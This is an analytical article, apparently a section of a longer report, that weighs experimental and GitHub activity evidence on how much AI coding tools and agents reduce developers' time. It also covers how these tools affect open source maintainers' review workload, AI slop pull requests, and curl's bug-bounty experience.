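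Even within one experiment, the estimated time saving can depend on which outcome is measured. At the companies in the Copilot study, users completed 26% more pull requests, made 14% more commits and ran 38% more builds. If hours worked and the size of each pull request, commit and build stayed the same, those increases would equal reductions of 21%, 12% and 28% in the time spent on each. The extra builds could mean that developers got more done, or that they accepted more suggestions on trial and ran the program to test them.

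These experiments tested older tools, so their results are limited evidence about 2026. The most recent of the four stopped collecting data in January 2025, 15 months before the Linux Foundation opened its survey. Agents that could take on a whole task were rare then, and METR's later pilot found that changing the model alone could cut the time for one task by 45%. Savings of about 20% with the older tools are therefore a reason to doubt that AI had halved the time for whole tasks by 2024, but developers could have saved more in spring 2026.

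## What activity records from GitHub and coding tools show

Unlike most of the controlled experiments, activity records run into 2026 and include many developers who use agents. But they measure output, not hours, so researchers have to assume how long people worked to estimate a time reduction from them.

Nothing else in the records is a good substitute for the missing hours. A developer may spend most of the time between opening and merging a pull request waiting for a reviewer. The number of lines changed has little to do with effort, since a developer can change 10,000 lines in a minute by renaming something throughout a project, or spend a day finding the one line that causes a bug. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied developers who started using Copilot in 2022. Before they started, they changed an average of 42,000 lines a week, about 20 times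 the median of 2,200. Nobody types 42,000 lines in a week, so a few enormous changes probably account for most of the average.

Coding tools log requests and accepted suggestions, which show when a developer used AI but not how long they spent reading its output or thinking about the design. Output is an even weaker measure of a developer's time when they use agents, because an agent can make commits while the developer is asleep.

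### Estimating an effect without an experiment

Researchers who can't assign AI tools at random have two main ways to account for differences between people who choose AI and people who don't.

One way to estimate a tool's effect is to find a rule that gives it to some people and withholds it from others who are nearly identical. Suppose a company offers free access to everyone who scores at least 70 on a test. People who scored 69 and 71 are probably much alike, so a jump in output at the cutoff is likely to come from the access. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It fails if people can manipulate their scores or if something else changes at 70, and its estimate applies only to people near the cutoff.

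The other method, difference-in-differences, compares the change among adopters with the change among similar non-adopters over the same period. Here is an invented example:

| | Commits per month before | Commits per month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted the tool | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Similar projects that did not | 40 | 50 | +10 |

Similar projects gained ten commits without the tool, so the adopters would probably have reached 50 anyway. The estimated effect is the adopters' gain of 20 minus those ten, which leaves ten commits, a 20% increase over the expected 50. A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect by counting all 20.

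This is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Researchers check whether the groups followed similar trends in the months before adoption, but this check can't detect other changes that began at the same time as adoption, such as a burst of work on a new feature. If the new feature alone would have taken the adopters to 58 commits, the tool added two commits rather than ten.

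### Free Copilot for open source maintainers

When Copilot went on general sale in June 2022, GitHub gave it free to maintainers of popular open source projects, using a cutoff in a secret ranking to decide who qualified. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) compares about 5,500 maintainers within 100 places of the cutoff on either side, from July 2022 to July 2023. At the time, Copilot only completed code.

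The researchers sorted each maintainer's public actions on GitHub into categories. Coding included uploading commits, opening pull requests, and creating or copying repositories. Project management included handling bug reports and reviewing other people's pull requests. Coding made up about 49% of actions for maintainers who just qualified, compared with 43% for those who just missed the cutoff. Project management made up 30% for those who just qualified and 40% for those who just missed. Maintainers who qualified also worked with fewer people and tried more new projects and programming languages.

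The study measures shares of actions, not hours, so it can't show how much time Copilot saved on a task. For example, a maintainer who uploads the same change in three parts instead of one appears to do more coding, even if the work takes no more time.

The size of the shift is doubtful. GitHub didn't tell maintainers that they qualified, and only about 16% of those just inside the cutoff used Copilot during the year, compared with 10% of those just outside. If Copilot caused the whole ten-point fall in project management, and only its users changed their behavior, project management's share of their work must have fallen by more than 60 points, even though the average share was only 40% before the fall. Something else may have differed between the groups, or Copilot users may have affected how their colleagues worked.

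Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a difference-in-differences check and found much smaller effects, with coding rising by less than one percentage point and project management falling by about one. When they restricted the first method to maintainers closest to the cutoff, both of its estimates roughly halved. Coding rose and project management fell in every version. The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because they appear to treat each week of a maintainer's activity as an independent observation, even though one person's weeks are very similar.

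The study also misses private work. About 46% of Copilot use fell in weeks when the maintainer had no public activity. GitHub helped pay for the research, and one co-author worked there and another at its owner, Microsoft. Boysel later led the Linux Foundation report behind the 52% estimate, and another co-author, Frank Nagle, is the foundation's advising chief economist, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

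### How much code AI writes

Some coding agents sign their commits. Counting those commits gives a minimum for AI use, because developers can also commit an agent's work under their own names, and autocomplete leaves no signature. In February 2026, METR put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits at about 4%, and Demirer and colleagues found that it passed 5% of public commits early that year.

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Simone Daniotti and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognize AI-written Python functions and applied it to 80 million commits that 200,000 developers made between 2018 and 2024. By December 2024, AI was writing an estimated 30.1% of Python functions from US developers. Newer GitHub users relied on AI more than long-time users did.

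*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the research as finding that moving to 30% AI use increased a developer's commits per quarter by 2.4%. A rough calculation suggests that a 52% saving would have produced a much larger increase. Suppose the AI-written functions would have taken 30% of coding time by hand, and coding was 40% of the developer's work. The total time for the same work would fall by about 6% (0.52 × 0.30 × 0.40), and a developer who kept working the same hours would make nearly 7% more commits.

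The estimate of 2.4% is about a third of that. AI may have saved less than 52%, or it may have written mostly short, easy functions that would have taken less than 30% of the time. Detection errors could also hide part of the effect, since mistaking some AI users for non-users makes the two groups look more alike. The data end before agents became common, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

### Cursor in open source projects and companies

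He and colleagues studied projects that adopted Cursor, the code editor most of METR's developers used in the first trial. Developers can add a file of instructions for Cursor's AI to a project, and GitHub records the date. The researchers found 806 projects that had added such a file between January 2024 and March 2025, and compared them with 1,380 that had not. They matched projects by programming language and by activity over the previous six months, so that a growing project would not be paired with a shrinking one. Most of the projects that adopted Cursor were small, with a median of three contributors.

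In the first month, the adopters made 55% more commits than expected and added several times as many lines of code. In the second month, commits were up by only 14%, and after that the gain disappeared. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose by 29%. Commits rose by 3%, which could easily be due to chance.

The code also became harder to maintain. An automatic checker gave 30% more warnings about possible bugs, security flaws and other problems, and its measure of complexity, or how hard code is to follow, rose by 42%. Unlike the rise in output, these increases lasted. Much of both increases came from having more code. In a separate analysis that accounted for project size and how fast the project was changing, Cursor raised complexity by 9% and had no clear effect on the number of warnings.

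Complex code slows later work, but He and colleagues don't think this alone explains why the gain vanished. They estimate that complexity would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel Cursor's effect on output. They think the gain also vanished because many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and stopped using it. Output remained higher in months when developers were still updating their instructions to Cursor, which supports this explanation.

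The study can't show whether Cursor saves time compared with working without AI. Nearly half of the adopting projects contained signs of other AI tools, and developers in the comparison group may have used ChatGPT or Copilot without leaving a trace. The 3% is therefore the effect of adding Cursor to whatever developers already used. Many of the projects adopted Cursor before February 2025, when its agent became the default.

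Research on companies has found larger gains. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied merged changes at organizations that adopted Cursor's agent. Merged changes are better evidence of useful work than commits because somebody has accepted them. Demirer and colleagues place his result among estimates of 35% to 40% more output. That is equivalent to 26% to 29% less time per change if hours and the size of changes stay the same. Hao He and colleagues suggest that companies may also keep gains that volunteers lose, since managers can require people to keep using a tool and companies often have stricter quality checks.

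LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that nearly two-thirds of first messages in Sarkar's study asked the agent to write code. Others asked it to explain an error, interpret existing code or draw up a plan, and more experienced developers made more of these requests. An explanation that saves an hour of reading increases the number of merged changes only if the developer uses that hour to finish something else.

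### Whether developers soon rewrite the code

A developer who writes code in half the time but has to rewrite it the following week saves less than half the time overall. GitClear, a company that analyzes code, claimed in 2024 that AI was increasing code churn, which it defined as the percentage of lines that developers change or revert within two weeks of writing them.

*Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* measured code churn in 151 projects where developers had mentioned using ChatGPT or Copilot. It treated the first mention as the date of adoption and compared the 360 days before it with the 360 days after. The average share of a commit's lines that developers changed again within two weeks fell from 68% to 50%, and the average share of files fell from 17% to 6%. Line churn fell significantly in 87 projects, rose significantly in 33 and showed no significant change in 31.

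The fall in churn doesn't establish that AI improved the code. There was no comparison group, and projects often become more stable as they age, which would reduce churn even without AI. The researchers found a significant break in trend at the date of the first mention of AI in only 30 of 149 projects, though developers may have started using AI long before that mention. The results are evidence against a general surge in quick rewriting, at least with early tools.

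The churn results are also compatible with the rise in complexity after projects adopted Cursor, because churn counts only what developers fix within two weeks. Code that works but is hard to follow can go untouched for a year before it slows anyone down.

### From lines of code to released software

The most detailed records of recent tools come from Demirer and colleagues, who combined public GitHub data up to March 2026 with Microsoft's confidential records of Copilot use. They followed more than 100,000 developers and distinguished between autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone.

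By 2025, so many people were using AI privately that the researchers could not trust a comparison group from the same year. They instead compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. With this method, anything else that raised activity in 2025 but not 2024 would look like an effect of AI.

The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column converts the results for agents that work alongside the developer into time reductions, assuming that hours worked and the amount of work in each unit did not change.

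| Output | Change with autocomplete | Change with agents | Equivalent time reduction with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | 88% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 65% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 52% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 39% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 17% |

The figure for commits matches the Linux Foundation's 52% by coincidence. The same method gives figures from 17% to 88% for the same tools, depending on what the researchers count, and no row directly measures coding time.

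The 109% is also an average of each developer's percentage change, so someone who makes one commit a month counts as much as someone who makes 100. Commits roughly tripled among the least active quarter of developers and rose by 62% among the most active quarter. Weighting the four groups by their normal output gives an increase of about 70% in total commits, equivalent to a 41% reduction in time.

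People often start using a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, which could make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to Docker, a tool without AI that packages software so it runs on different computers. Commits rose sharply in the first week after developers adopted Docker, then settled at 23% above their previous level. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, so 23% is a rough upper limit on how much busy periods inflate the long-term results for AI. The early spike also suggests that part of the first-month surge in the Cursor study was not caused by AI.

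Commits rose by 199% among people who adopted Claude Code and by 43% among those who adopted GitHub's own agent. The difference could be because one tool is better or because different people chose it. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the effect grew sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025, so studies of older models may understate the current effect.

Agents that complete tasks alone added further commits equal to about a third of what developers had made before. An hour of such an agent's work may need only a few minutes of the developer's time, so dividing the developer's hours by total commits no longer gives the time anyone spent writing code.

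### Why faster coding adds less at each later stage

The gains in the table shrink at every step from writing code to releasing software. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work between steps. People have to decide which changes belong together, check them and judge when the software is ready. MIT Sloan quotes Demirer as saying that some bottlenecks are technical jobs people still do because AI does them badly.

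The researchers describe the effect with a formula. If one stage produces *A* times as much as before, and people put the same effort into the next stage, the next stage produces this many times as much as before:

growth at the next stage = [θ × *A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and ρ depends on how well extra output can make up for a lack of human effort. Fitting the formula to the autocomplete results gave θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3. A negative ρ means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%.

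The same formula can be used to see what a 52% reduction in coding time would do. A developer who spent the same hours writing code would produce about 2.1 times as many lines. Applying the formula once for each stage gives these results:

| Stage | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 108% |
| Files | 44% |
| Commits | 26% |
| Pull requests | 17% |
| Projects worked on | 12% |
| Releases | 8% |

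These numbers are only illustrative. The researchers chose two values to fit five results and assumed the same values apply at every stage. The formula also underestimates the effect of agents, which can help with the later stages as well as the first. But it shows that an 8% rise in releases is compatible with halving the time spent writing code.

More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software either. About 100,000 new iPhone apps came out in April 2026, up from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025. But Demirer and colleagues found no increase in how much people used each month's new apps in the three months after release.

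### Figures from companies that sell to engineering teams

DX, a productivity-measurement vendor, tracked 40 companies from November 2024 to February 2026. Their use of AI rose by 65% on average, and the number of pull requests rose by about 10%. The companies were already using some AI at the start, so these figures don't show how working with AI compares with working without it. If AI had already raised output by 20% before November 2024, another 10% would make the total gain 32% (1.2 × 1.1). One reader objected instead that coding AI wasn't really usable in 2024, so companies whose use had risen by only 65% since then hadn't properly adopted it, and the extra pull requests might have another cause.

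Jellyfish's *What 800 Companies Tell Us About AI-assisted Engineering* reports productivity gains of 15% to 100% for organizations using Cursor, with the largest gains among the most consistent users. Jellyfish sells software that tracks the work of engineering teams, including their use of AI, so it benefits when companies think AI use matters. The most consistent users may also have been more productive to begin with, or do work that suits AI especially well, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations from the effect of Cursor.

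### When output records would count against the 52%

A small rise in output is evidence against a 52% reduction only if a large rise should have followed. That depends on how much of the work is coding and what developers do with the time they save. Let *c* be coding's share of the time a task takes, and *f* the share of saved time that goes into more tasks of the same kind. AI then saves *s* = 0.52 × *c* of the time for each task, and the number of finished tasks changes by this factor:

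new output / old output = [1 − *s* × (1 − *f*)] / (1 − *s*)

| Coding's share of the work | Rise in finished tasks if half the saved time goes into similar tasks | Rise if all of it does |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5% | 9% |
| 40% | 13% | 26% |
| 70% | 29% | 57% |

If developers spend none of the saved time on similar tasks, output doesn't rise. This could plausibly happen in open source, where a volunteer who finishes early can stop for the evening.

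A small rise in output would be evidence against the 52% estimate if the records covered developers who spend most of their time writing code, work the same hours as before, and use the time they save on similar tasks. Suppose a team spends 70% of its time coding and completes only 5% more changes of similar size. That would imply that coding time fell by about 7%. None of the studies described here has all of this information. For example, the 3% rise in commits after projects adopted Cursor was measured without any record of hours and by comparison with people who may also have been using AI.

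A large rise in output can't confirm the 52% either. If developers make 109% more commits but also work 30% longer, the time per commit falls by 38%, not 52%. New tools can easily lead people to work longer, especially those who code for pleasure.

Researchers could learn more by combining output with a log of how long developers actively work in their editors, as Google did in its experiment. The Linux Foundation's survey didn't ask for names, so researchers can't check its respondents this way or match their answers to activity on GitHub.

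## Review work and the effect on a whole project

Writing code is only part of the work on an open source project, so a 52% cut in coding time reduces total working time by much less. The Linux Foundation's respondents also estimated that AI saves 44% of the time they spend on review and feedback. Let *c* be the share of a person's hours that went into writing code before AI, and *v* the share that went into reviewing other people's changes. The time left for the same work is then:

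time left = 1 − 0.52*c* − 0.44*v*

For example, a developer who spends 30% of the time coding and 20% reviewing would need about 76% of the original time (1 − 0.156 − 0.088), a saving of 24%. The formula includes no saving on the other half of the developer's work. This may be too pessimistic, because respondents reported savings of at least 19% on every activity in the survey. If the other half also took 19% less time, the total saving would be 34%.

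The formula also assumes a fixed amount of work, but contributors who code faster can submit more changes, and somebody has to review them. Let *g* be the number of submissions a person reviews, divided by the number before AI. Each review still takes 56% of the old time, so:

time left = 1 − 0.52*c* − *v* + 0.56*vg*

The next table applies this to the same developer and to a hypothetical maintainer who spends 10% of their time coding and 60% reviewing. The last column shows the maintainer's hours if AI doesn't speed up reviews.

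| Submissions to review | Developer's total time | Maintainer's total time | Maintainer's total time if reviews are no shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −24% | −32% | −5% |
| 50% more | −19% | −15% | +25% |
| Twice as many | −13% | +2% | +55% |
| Three times as many | −2% | +36% | +115% |

If submissions don't increase, the maintainer saves more than the developer. But the maintainer's saving disappears when submissions rise by 94%, while the developer's lasts until submissions have more than tripled.

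### What maintainers reported

The Linux Foundation reports that 59% of maintainers have seen contributions grow since generative AI arrived. Among maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors, the share is 69%. These are shares of maintainers and don't show how much contributions grew, so a reader can't use them to place a project in the table.

In the large projects, 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews longer. Carter attributes this to submissions that look clean but lack proper tests or don't fit the project's design. A maintainer can reject obviously broken code in a minute but may need an hour to discover that tidy code solves the wrong problem.

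Carter also writes that burnout has replaced code quality as the main concern in large projects, but the difference is small. According to Rudra, 63% of these maintainers named burnout and 60% named the quality of contributions. If 50 of them answered, the gap is one or two people. The 95% confidence interval for the 64% who reported longer reviews would then run from about 51% to 77%.

The formula leaves out some of the work that new contributors create. Rudra reports that 71% of maintainers think AI makes it easier for newcomers to start contributing. But Zorz notes that the maintainers who told the foundation newcomers now need extra mentoring outnumber those who said newcomers need less. The same people usually do both the mentoring and the reviewing.

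### How much of the incoming work is slop

Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests are AI slop, or 31% in large projects. Only 111 people gave an estimate, and nobody checked their answers against the pull requests. Antipov adds that a chart label in the report combines "low quality" with "AI-generated". If the question used similar wording, some people may have counted good code written with AI.

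The survey also has no comparable figure from before generative AI. Maintainers have always received some poor pull requests, so AI can't be responsible for all of the 25%.

If the foundation simply averaged people's answers, a project with ten pull requests a month counted as much as one with a thousand. In that case, slop would by these estimates make up more than 25% of all pull requests across the projects, because large projects usually receive more pull requests and their maintainers reported more slop.

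Contributors described their own work more favorably. In the same survey, 61% said they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it. Both accounts could be accurate. Careful contributors may be more likely to answer a survey, and one careless person using an AI agent can send dozens of pull requests.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) used project records rather than recollections to count pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop. The number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026, in the middle of the Linux Foundation's survey, so respondents may have been describing the worst months so far. However, some of the rise could reflect maintainers using the label more often. Most maintainers gave no reason for flagging or closing a pull request, and the stated reasons ranged from failed builds to a feeling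 that the code "looks AI to me". Contributors had disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of cases.

Maintainers rarely merged the flagged pull requests and typically closed them within three days. Time to closure doesn't measure the minutes they spent on each one, which largely determine how much work slop adds. If slop makes up 25% of submissions, a maintainer handles one piece of slop for every three useful changes. This adds 33% to the review time per useful change if each rejection takes as long as a normal review, and 8% if it takes a quarter as long. With 31% slop, the additions are 45% and 11%.

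### How reviews can be both faster and longer

The 44% saving and the complaints about longer reviews probably come from different comparisons. The 44% is based on respondents' estimates of how much time AI saves them when they review code. Maintainers who were asked about longer reviews considered how AI-assisted contributions had affected their work, whether or not they used AI themselves.

Suppose a typical change used to take an hour to review, and a typical AI-assisted change would take two hours to review without AI because the reviewer has to work out what the contributor never understood. A reviewer who saves 44% of that time by using AI finishes in 67 minutes, which is 53 minutes faster than without AI but still longer than the review took before contributors used AI. With a 44% saving, reviews become longer whenever the changes would take at least 79% more time to review without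 AI than changes used to take (1 / 0.56 = 1.79).

Waiting time could also explain the conflict. Carter describes the finding as longer review *cycles*, which may include days when a pull request sits in a queue. A maintainer who spends ten hours a week on one-hour reviews can handle ten changes. If AI cuts each review to 34 minutes, the maintainer can handle nearly 18. But if 20 arrive each week, the backlog grows by about two a week, and contributors wait longer and longer even though each review is quicker.

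The answers may also come from different people. The 64% covers only maintainers of large projects, while the 44% covers respondents in general, according to news accounts. Someone who runs a small project and knows all its contributors could save time on every review, and that wouldn't contradict the experience of a maintainer who receives a lot of code from strangers.

### What developers do with the time they save

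Most developers in the survey put at least some of the time they save back into software. Besides the two-thirds who work on technical debt, Goodtech reports that 71% try out unfamiliar frameworks (ready-made foundations for building programs) and 53% work on automated tests. Only 16% said they now spend less time on open source. People could evidently choose several answers, since the percentages add up to far more than 100%. The figures don't show how many hours they spent on each activity.

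Nearly as many developers in the survey spent their saved time on new features as on technical debt, and many must have done both. The survey therefore doesn't support Goodtech's interpretation that developers chose to repair old code instead of adding features.

Repairs, tests and features can all add to a maintainer's review work because they can all arrive as pull requests. If contributors kept coding for the same hours and did the same kind of work, a 52% time reduction would let them submit 2.1 times as many changes. Reviewers who save 44% of their time on each change can handle only 1.8 times as many in the same hours. If reviewers were already fully occupied, the project could merge at most 79% more changes, and the rest would wait.

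Slop lowers that limit. If a quarter of submissions are slop, up from none before AI, and each takes as long to review as a useful change, reviewers can review 34% more useful changes than before (1.79 × 0.75). If AI doesn't shorten reviews at all, they can review 25% fewer. In that case the project would merge fewer useful changes than it did before AI, even though every contributor writes code twice as fast. Projects can avoid this by finding more reviewers or rejecting slop quickly.

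### Merge times in projects that used Copilot

*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* measures this trade-off using data from 2021 and 2022. Fangchen Song, Ashish Agarwal and Wen Wen compared 4,491 projects whose developers used Copilot with 3,146 whose developers did not. They used trends in the second group to estimate how the first would have developed without Copilot.

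| Measure | Estimated change with Copilot |
|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | +5.9% |
| Developers with merged pull requests | +3.4% |
| Merged pull requests per developer | +2.1% |
| Average time from submission to merge | +8% |
| Reviews of merged pull requests by core developers | +5.9% |
| Pull requests merged within ten days | +5.1% |

Projects merged more changes but took longer to merge each one. The number merged within ten days still rose, so the extra contributions outweighed the delay. Reported bugs per merged pull request did not clearly change, which is some evidence that quality did not fall.

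The 8% increase is in elapsed time, not hours of work. Pull requests in these projects took an average of 356 hours, or about 15 days, to merge, so the increase is more than a day. The time from first review to acceptance also rose, so the delay wasn't only a longer wait for the first review.

Reviews grew at the same rate as merged changes, so each merged change received about as many reviews as before. Discussion per change rose by 6.5%. Song and colleagues describe this measure as the number of comments, but it averages 220 per pull request, while the totals in their paper imply fewer than two comments. It probably counts words or characters. The increase could mean that reviewers found more problems or that contributors had more ideas to discuss.

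Song and colleagues may have missed much of the burden on maintainers because they measured reviewing and discussion only for pull requests that projects eventually merged, which leaves out time spent reading and rejecting bad submissions. This omission mattered less in 2022 than it would now, when maintainers complain about low-quality AI-generated submissions, so the results can't show whether today's projects still benefit overall.

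### Whether experienced developers write less code

More contributions could also leave a project's best developers with less time to code. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examined this in open source projects owned by Microsoft, whose employees had early access to Copilot. The preview version, released in June 2021, officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The study compared 1,660 projects that mainly used those languages with 1,095 that mainly used others, such as Java and C++, over the year before and the year after the preview's release.

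Pull requests rose by 4.3% in the projects with supported languages. After adjusting for this rise, contributors also made 2.4% more follow-up commits to pull requests they had already submitted. Xu and colleagues interpret this rework as a sign of lower initial quality, but the increase is small.

The researchers also followed 1,699 people who contributed to several of the projects. Among the quarter who had been most active before Copilot, commits fell by 19% and reviews rose by 6.5%. Among the least active quarter, commits rose by 43.5%. The researchers conclude that Copilot helped occasional contributors produce more code, while experienced developers spent less time coding so they could review it.

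The evidence for that last step is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the change in reviews runs from a 1% fall to a 14% rise, so the increase could be due to chance. There is better evidence that these developers reviewed code in more projects, about 5% more. Xu and colleagues estimate that each experienced developer did about ten more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. Each additional review would have to displace about 16 commits to explain the whole fall.

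Experienced developers submitted an estimated 7% or so more pull requests, though the increase could be chance. They may therefore have produced as much as before but in fewer, larger commits, which would be a natural result of using a tool that writes several lines at once.

Part of the pattern may be unrelated to Copilot, because people who were unusually busy one year tend to be less busy the next, and people who did almost nothing tend to do more. Comparing the busiest developers only with equally busy ones in the other languages would remove this effect, but the published equations don't make clear whether the researchers did so. The paper also drops a minus sign in a calculation, and so reports that experienced developers' commits fell by 42.9% relative to everyone else's. The correct figure is 30%.

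Song and colleagues found that core developers' share of merged pull requests rose after Copilot arrived, nearly the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found about who gained. The two teams defined experienced developers differently. Song's result is the stronger of the two on this point because Song and colleagues knew which projects had Copilot users, while Xu and colleagues had to infer access from the programming language. Both studies found that more code came in and that accepting it took more effort or time, but the effects were a few percent, and the tools were far weaker than the agents of 2026.

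### Maintainers who use AI, and the case of curl

According to Zorz, three in four maintainers use AI themselves to help vet submissions, usually to summarize a change or look for errors in its logic. A summary can help a maintainer reject slop in minutes, which would keep the review time near the lower of the estimates above. It helps less with a change that works but doesn't suit the project, because the maintainers may never have written down the reasons.

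The burden can also change quickly, as it did at curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In 2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said the project was overwhelmed by AI slop in the reports it received from outsiders claiming to have found security flaws. Xu and colleagues note that in January 2026 curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for finding such flaws. By April, Zorz reports, Stenberg said that the slop reports had stopped and that curl was receiving more and more "really good security reports", almost all of them produced with AI.

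Better AI models could explain the change, since a tool that can test a suspected flaw is less likely to report an imaginary one. Ending the payments could also explain it, because that removed the financial reason to send in whatever a chatbot produced. The two happened too close together to separate their effects. Stenberg's account also covers security reports, not pull requests.

Other organizations were still struggling later in the year. Antipov reports that in October, Google stopped accepting some reports to its reward program for flaws in open source software because of a flood of unverified automated submissions. In February, GitHub had discussed letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from trusted contributors. Google's experience fits the idea that paying for reports attracts slop, though it doesn't rule out better tools as a cause of curl's improvement.

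Useful reports also take time. A maintainer can close a worthless report, but has to confirm a real flaw, fix it and release the corrected version. AI could therefore make curl safer while leaving its maintainers with more work.
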